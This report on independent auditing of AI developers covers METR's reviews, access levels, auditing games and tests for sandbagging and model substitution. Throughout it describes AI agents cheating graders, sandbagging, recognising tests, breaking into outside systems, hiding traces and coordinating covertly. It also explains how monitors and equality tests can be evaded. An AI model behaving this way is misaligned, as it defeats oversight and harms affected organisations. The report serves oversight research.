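The checklist contained ten assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why.

Several items concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that METR was seeing the raw reasoning and not a summary, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating. METR also asked it to confirm that the model had not been trained in ways that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous capabilities, that there were no signs it had deliberately done badly on tests, and that no special tools made it more capable than METR had seen. In a catch-all item, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the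 model could be.

A checklist makes it harder for a company to mislead by omission. A company that leaves an essential fact out of a report may be able to defend every sentence in it, but if it also confirms that it has withheld nothing essential, it has made a false statement. However, many of METR's items cover only what the company knows or has observed. If nobody at the company has looked for reasons to distrust its tests, it can honestly confirm that it knows of none.

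METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could privately contact the volunteers and other staff. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from the company's answers. This is mildly reassuring, but one employee is unlikely to have first-hand knowledge of everything on the list.

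Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company. The correction matters because a developer may rely on the chain of thought to monitor its internal agents. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

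When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. METR could catch an honest mistake, as it did with the chain of thought, but it probably would not have caught a company willing to lie on the checklist and brief its staff.

### How METR grades problems

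METR grades each issue by how much it could change the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change it. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a particular claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion itself. A draft of the October 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime.

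Three significant issues remained. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims without writing them down, and to recognise a test without reasoning about it in words. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

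These grades are easy to misread. A report can rest on poor arguments and still receive no critical grade if the reviewers believe its conclusion for other reasons, as happened in 2026.

### The reviews of March, May and October 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several more times in 2026. The amount of evidence varied a lot, and in three of the four reviews below, Anthropic could have stopped publication.

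| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted report, internal evidence, checklist, one interview | Checked the text under a non-disclosure agreement; changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one issue |
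| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Supplement on the evidence, survey questions, material from the March review | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Anthropic's internal report only | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan of its training tasks for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of them, but said people had done a basic check and the unscanned tasks didn't seem more worrying than the others. METR downgraded that issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out hidden side tasks, and said the model was probably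 worse at them than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR wrote one review of the original and another of the revision. The changes removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended reading the first. If reviewers published only the final review, a company could use them to find and fix problems in its report without the public learning of them.

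The May review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating the company's research, mainly on the evidence of a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

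Three employees had originally said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five but not the other eleven, and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of the conversations. If a company questions only the employees who give worrying answers, it will not correct mistakes in the reassuring ones.

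The survey's wording was also a problem. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every employee had believed there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, all of them could have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met it. The question also appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have led people to give low estimates.

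METR later learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR's March review had criticised Anthropic's summary of the survey but repeated its error that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. Any reviewer who works from a company's account of its data risks doing the same.

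METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI progress could speed up dramatically even if people still chose the direction and models did everything else. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Without this evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and probably graded some issues as critical.

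METR relied on public use, which isn't available to anyone reviewing a model that never leaves the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. Without months of public experience to draw on, reviewers of such a model would need to run their own tests or get far better evidence from the company than the survey provided.

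The October 2026 review relied on less evidence than earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They made minor changes after feedback from the company, but none to their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

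Anthropic's veto matters, even though the company apparently never used it on these reviews. Readers see only the reviews a company allows, so they can't tell whether a company with a good record behaved well or blocked the bad reviews. In March and May, Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared.

More access can also change the findings. With extensive non-public data in November, METR still judged the risk from automated research low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

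### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

METR examined whether Anthropic's arguments about risk were sound. A compliance review has a narrower scope and checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out the choices involved in such a review and suggest three levels of ambition.

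| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What do they examine? | High-level governance documents | Those, plus records of procedures and staff interviews | Those, plus daily operations and technical systems |
| How do they measure compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a full list of specific controls |
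| What do others learn? | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | The public gets a summary; key stakeholders get detailed results |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to the company's plans | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| When? | On an ad hoc basis | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

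An auditor's choice of information sources matters most when assessing internal use. Homewood and colleagues sort these sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as approval emails and internal reports, record how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources include staff interviews and observations of employees carrying out a task. Technical sources include system logs, monitoring tools and the models themselves. Signed statements by managers belong to the structural tier, which Homewood and colleagues acknowledge provides only limited assurance. An assurance checklist is a more probing version of such a statement, but it still depends on the honesty and knowledge of the people who fill it in.

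Reviewers also have to turn vague promises into something they can test. If a framework promises that the company's safety argument for a model will stay accurate after release, the company could translate this into specific controls, such as having two named people monitor the argument and reviewing threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls and records whether each one is in place. Alternatively, the reviewer can grade the maturity of each process, from improvised to continually improving. Testing controls works better for a claim like "we monitor our internal agents", because it is easier to establish that a review was missed than that a process is immature.

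The minimalist version would establish very little about internal use. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four's AI expertise as low, so an accountant with little knowledge of AI would compare general documents with a vaguely worded framework, and the public would learn only that the comparison had been made. The paper's middle option is a much better starting point. It pairs accountants, who have compliance experience, with AI evaluators, who understand the models but lack that experience.

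Deeper access carries risks for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite the case of an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a cloud security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. They recommend logging which files reviewers open and giving reviewers access only to what their job requires.

### What the documents leave out

Careful reading of a developer's report can expose a miscounted survey or a missing step in an argument, but not an incident that the company left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz generally welcomes Anthropic's August report for its candour, but only on the presumption that the company is not silently omitting the worst of what it knows.

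Companies also miss things their own models do. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents opened files belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, but OpenAI did not learn of this until August. A reviewer who read every document OpenAI had in July would have found nothing about it, and every employee could truthfully have said they knew of no such case.

Anthropic missed one incident for months. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan overlooked a set of transcripts, which the company identified in August while collecting material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early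 version of Opus 4.6.

METR had published its March and May reviews of Opus 4.6 before Anthropic knew that an early version of the model had broken into a real system. A better checklist or more honest answers would not have revealed the incident. Someone had to search the transcripts, and Anthropic found the missing ones only because an outsider had asked for material.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the original search, but Claude did not review the other 98% or so of the transcripts, so the result depends heavily on how well the first scan recognised internet access.

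A written policy can also describe a safeguard accurately while that safeguard is switched off for some users. The Next Web reports that the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A reviewer would have found the gap by testing the contractors' version, but not by reading a document that said the company's models have such filters.

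Agents may even tamper with the evidence. The security firm Asymmetric Security reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had hidden traces of their activity after gaining unauthorised access to government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. If an agent can alter or delete such traces, even an honest report from its developer may be based on incomplete records.

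### Employees as witnesses

Employees can tell a reviewer things that were never written down, such as that a monitor kept crashing or that a team ignores its alerts. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. A reviewer may learn more from a private conversation with the engineer who runs a monitoring system than from a long policy on monitoring.

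But employees have good reasons to keep quiet. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Many also have a financial interest in the company's success. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and a successful model launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward.

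If a developer asks staff to volunteer for interviews, those who come forward will probably be people who are comfortable talking, and the developer may learn who they are. Reviewers get a better sample if they choose interviewees themselves from a full staff list and include people who recently left the team. Anonymous surveys also help, as long as the questions are more neutral than those in Anthropic's survey.

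During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risk. This is weak evidence because employees might have had nothing to report or might not have trusted the channel, and METR had only Anthropic's account of what had come through it.

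California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting that they reasonably believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues with the power to act, but outside auditors are not among the listed recipients. An engineer who told an auditor about a broken monitor could therefore have weaker legal protection than one who told the state. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

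Some employees speak publicly after leaving. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. Robinson resigned because he found the industry's current path unacceptable, and he argued that its problems lay in company culture as well as in rules. His view deserves weight because he wrote the kind of document that reviewers rely on, but an auditor can't tell from a general complaint about culture which statement to check.

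### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. It said an internal investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust essential to its work. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, reports that the alleged recipient was an external AI safety group. OpenAI did not name the researchers, but The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times.

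All three researchers had been posting publicly about AI safety in the weeks before. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Wang had warned against rushing towards AI that improves itself. Someone who distrusts OpenAI could conclude that it had removed three internal critics, at least two of whom worked on safety, for talking to an evaluator.

Korbak's posts complicate that reading. On 11 September he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated some open criticism, so the allegation about confidential information may well be the real reason. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule to tell an evaluator something it needs to know. Which account matters more depends on what the researchers shared and whether the evaluator was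 entitled to it.

The dismissals could make employees more cautious with outside evaluators even if OpenAI was fully justified. An engineer unsure whether an answer is confidential now has a strong reason to say nothing. Companies can partly address this with little effort by telling staff in writing, before a review begins, which topics they may discuss with the reviewers and that doing so does not breach their confidentiality agreements.

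## Tests of models the developer hands over

Testing a model gives an auditor evidence beyond the developer's own reports. If a report claims that a model can't break into a server, the auditor can set up a server and see whether the model breaks in. But the developer chooses which model to hand over and how much of it the auditor can see. The auditor also has to work out whether the results apply to the models that staff use every day.

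### What different kinds of access allow

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish between black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

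Developers also offer access that falls between these categories, such as an interface that shows the model's reasoning.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an interface | Measure performance on chosen tasks and try to provoke bad behaviour | How the model behaves on prompts nobody tried |
| Answers with safety filters off | Measure what the model could do for someone who got past the filters | Whether staff use this version |
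| Raw reasoning text | Look for plans to cheat or deceive | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Weights | Inspect activations, and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | Where the company runs the model, and with which tools |
| Training data and code | Search for examples that could have taught bad behaviour | Whether the company left anything out |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. A tester who gets a model to write working malware has proved that it can, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because the tester may have used the wrong prompts or the model may have held back.

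### Auditing games

In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand what problems the model has, so a clean report could mean either that the model is safe or that the auditor is weak. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to conceal an objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used interpretability tools (which look for meaningful patterns in activations), adversarial prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface.

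This result fits the view that deep access matters, but a single game is weak evidence for it. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The game also involved only one model and one planted objective. Anthropic can't rerun it with the same people, because they now know the answer.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the game, since each agent can start without knowing the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

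AuditBench tests the value of access on a much larger scale. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

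White-box tools helped with some models but did worse than the best black-box ones. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced false reports of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on how they had trained the models. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

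These results contradict Anthropic's game less than they seem to. None of the tools in AuditBench searched the training data, which had been very useful to Anthropic's agents. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human expert might make better use of activations. But AuditBench shows that giving an auditor the weights achieves little without good tools for studying them.

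The low success rates also limit how much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and uses a method that would find it 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 7%.

### Models that deliberately underperform

Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, is a particular problem for auditors because companies often choose safeguards based on tests of what a model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built a game around this behaviour with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared three honest models and two that deliberately did badly on certain tests. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages,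 to confuse the auditors.

The auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours, but at first they couldn't retrain the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling all five honest would have got three right. They were suspicious of all three honest models and recommended one of the two sandbagging models as the only one fit for release.

The testers did somewhat better with another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test restored its full performance. This revealed that the model they had recommended was sandbagging, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to retrain every model on every test. Retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

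Taylor and colleagues used one team of auditors and directly trained their models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. Models that learned to sandbag by accident could be easier to catch, especially if they wrote about it in their reasoning. Still, an auditor who wants to establish a model's full abilities should ask for permission to retrain it. Restoring hidden performance is easier than proving that the model hid it, and is usually enough for deciding on safeguards.

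### Matching the weights with a hash

This work is wasted if the company's staff use a different model. The simplest check is to compare cryptographic hashes of the weights file the auditor tested and the one staff use. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters that is always the same for the same file and completely different if even one weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

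The auditor computes the hash of the model under test on a machine that the developer doesn't control, or at least watches the developer compute it. On a later date that the auditor chooses, the auditor repeats the calculation on the weights loaded on the machines that serve the developer's staff. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical. The auditor can publish the hash without revealing any of the weights, so a later auditor can check whether the developer still uses the same file.

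A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same. The company could give the model a new system prompt (its standing instructions), connect it to the company's codebase or turn off its filters without changing the hash. Later fine-tuning that alters the main file does change the hash, but no one will notice unless they calculate it again. Developers can also store fine-tuning in a small add-on file called an adapter, which leaves the main file and its hash unchanged. The auditor can close some of these gaps by also hashing the adapters, prompts, tool definitions and filter settings.

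Hashes can also raise false alarms. A developer may compress a model's weights to run it more cheaply, which changes every hash but may barely change the model's behaviour. Hashing a stored file also doesn't prove that a machine is running it, a problem that secure hardware is meant to solve.

### Comparing two models by their answers

An auditor who can't access the weights can instead compare the two models' answers. Most research on this concerns companies that sell access to models like Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. A seller might charge for one model and secretly run a cheaper one. The customer can collect answers from the seller and from a trusted copy of the model they paid for, then test whether both sets could have come from the same model.

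Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed an early version of this check in *Model Equality Testing*. In their main experiments, they collected 250 answers from each model, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts. Each answer was up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.

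Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the seller match at 14, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the seller at 11. The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, so the score is 12 + 14 − 22 = 4. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the score would be close to zero.

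A score of 4 could still be luck. To check, the auditor mixes all 500 answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the score, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 8 of the 1,000 random splits score 4 or more, chance alone would produce such a score about 0.8% of the time. That is below the usual cut-off of 5%, so the auditor would conclude that the models differ.

With samples of this size, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression, but it was much weaker at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. A difference doesn't prove that the seller swapped the model, since unusual settings can also change the answers.

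A dishonest seller can make this test much less useful. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model into those from the real one. When the compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest seller. A seller could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, but many services don't reveal them in full.

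*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method for detecting partial substitution, in which only some answers come from another model. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to calculate how improbable each answer is, corrects for settings that shift all the answers at once, and counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests and 10% of answers from another model, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that the researchers classed as honest.

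Two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the company's comparison. One was adapted from Gao and colleagues' method, and *DiFR* (2025) reports that the other typically needs about 100 answers from the trusted copy for each prompt. The company was evaluating its own method, so these results need independent confirmation.

The new method also failed badly in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, running on its developer's own platform. The detection rate was 0% even with 400 requests, and only 7% with 200 requests when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. This matters for audits of internal use because a developer is likely to have many closely related checkpoints, and an auditor would most need to tell those apart.

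Other tests use different kinds of output. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that models choose, which could suit internal agents that mostly take actions instead of writing prose. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show.

Unlike Llama's customers, an auditor of internal use has no independent copy of the model to compare against, because every copy of an unreleased model belongs to the developer. The auditor can still send the same prompts to the supplied model and, through an employee's account, to the model that staff use. The prompts should look like ordinary work, so that the developer can't easily route them to a different model. Closely matching responses would be decent evidence that the two models behave alike on those prompts, but they wouldn't reveal a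 second internal model that nobody had mentioned.

### Models that recognise tests

Even if the developer hands over the right model, it may behave differently when it appears to be under test. OpenAI studied this in its reasoning model o3 and published the results in March 2026. During one part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though OpenAI hadn't trained it on those tests. The model also reasoned about graders and monitoring more often in ordinary tests of its abilities.

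A model that behaves well because it expects someone to check may behave badly when it thinks nobody will. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that the company is less likely to log its actions. An auditor who tested that model in an obvious test environment could report good behaviour that wouldn't last inside the company.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the model writes down its thoughts about oversight. In one test, a late training checkpoint of o3 reasoned about oversight or grading in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, these figures had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. The model may have become better behaved, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

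More realistic tests could be harder to tell from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. The judge mistook the test for the real transcript in 4.6% of pairs at first, and in 32.8% when the researchers built the tests from real system prompts, tools and codebases. A judge guessing at random would be wrong about half the time.

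Realistic materials weren't enough for dramatic scenarios. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, adding them left the judge's error rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. Scenarios like this one are among those auditors most want to test, but they may look suspicious however well auditors build them.

When Kissane and colleagues made their tests more realistic, they found no significant change in how often the main model cheated. This result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only five coding scenarios, and most of the tests were still recognisable as tests. Auditors should still ask developers for the system prompts, tool definitions and sample codebases that staff use, because without them they are testing the model in a setting that nobody at the company works in. Developers can supply these with fairly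 little effort.

The setting also affects what a model can do. An auditor usually tests a model on an isolated machine with a few standard tools. Inside the company, the same model might be able to read private code, start training runs or use an employee's passwords. A model that fails to escape from the test machine could still cause damage with those permissions. Internal agents may run for months, while an outside test may last a few weeks, so the auditor is likely to miss rare behaviour.

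### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a test can be hard to interpret even with good access. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an interface. It also supplied a guide to setting up its coding agent and updated its answers to key questions from METR's earlier pilot.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted partial work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to grade it.

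| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these scoring methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, which might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

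METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so it still relied partly on the developer's evidence, even though the outside test was supposed to reduce that reliance.

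OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. This gave METR some reassurance, because it suggested that OpenAI could catch a model that misbehaved so openly. But METR warned that if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, it might have learned to avoid detection. METR said tests before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

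## Evaluators working inside the company

Evaluators who test a model through an interface miss evidence held inside the company, such as monitoring logs and the accounts of the engineers who run the models. In 2026 several developers let outsiders see some of this material, and Anthropic and OpenAI let some outsiders work on site. These people are usually called embedded evaluators, but the term covers both a researcher who spends six days in the building and a team with company laptops and nearly the same tools as the staff.

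### METR's pilot with four developers

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR used information from the companies, including their models' raw reasoning, along with its own tests, published research and the findings of a separate exercise at Anthropic in which embedded testers played the attacker.

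METR sorted this evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

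None of the four companies could block the public report as a whole, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company saw a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response.

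METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers therefore can't use the report to work out which of the four companies is most careful. They also can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left, because the terms allowed companies to leave without public notice.

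METR could test for itself what a model could do, but it relied largely on the companies' answers to learn how staff used the models and how much of that use the monitors covered. If a company had described its monitoring wrongly, METR would have had few ways to notice.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR and one from another non-profit, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

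METR published the results in a short report on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main goal seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, while three people working eight-hour days for six days would have 144. The researchers acknowledged that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability are significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or really hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

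This most affects judgements about why hundreds of agents acted as they did, because those depend on reading messages in context, where a careless AI summary does the most damage. It has less effect on message counts, which are mechanical, and on quoted messages, which a person can check against the original in a minute. The researchers also started from a breach that everyone knew about, so their work provides little evidence of whether others went unnoticed.

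In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in how the company monitors its own agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

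The assessors found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the assessors couldn't independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had holes in July, but only the company's word that it has closed them.

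### METR's staff access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic described this access as broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

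METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices at Anthropic without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, including customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. These are much better terms than METR had in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, when the company could veto publication.

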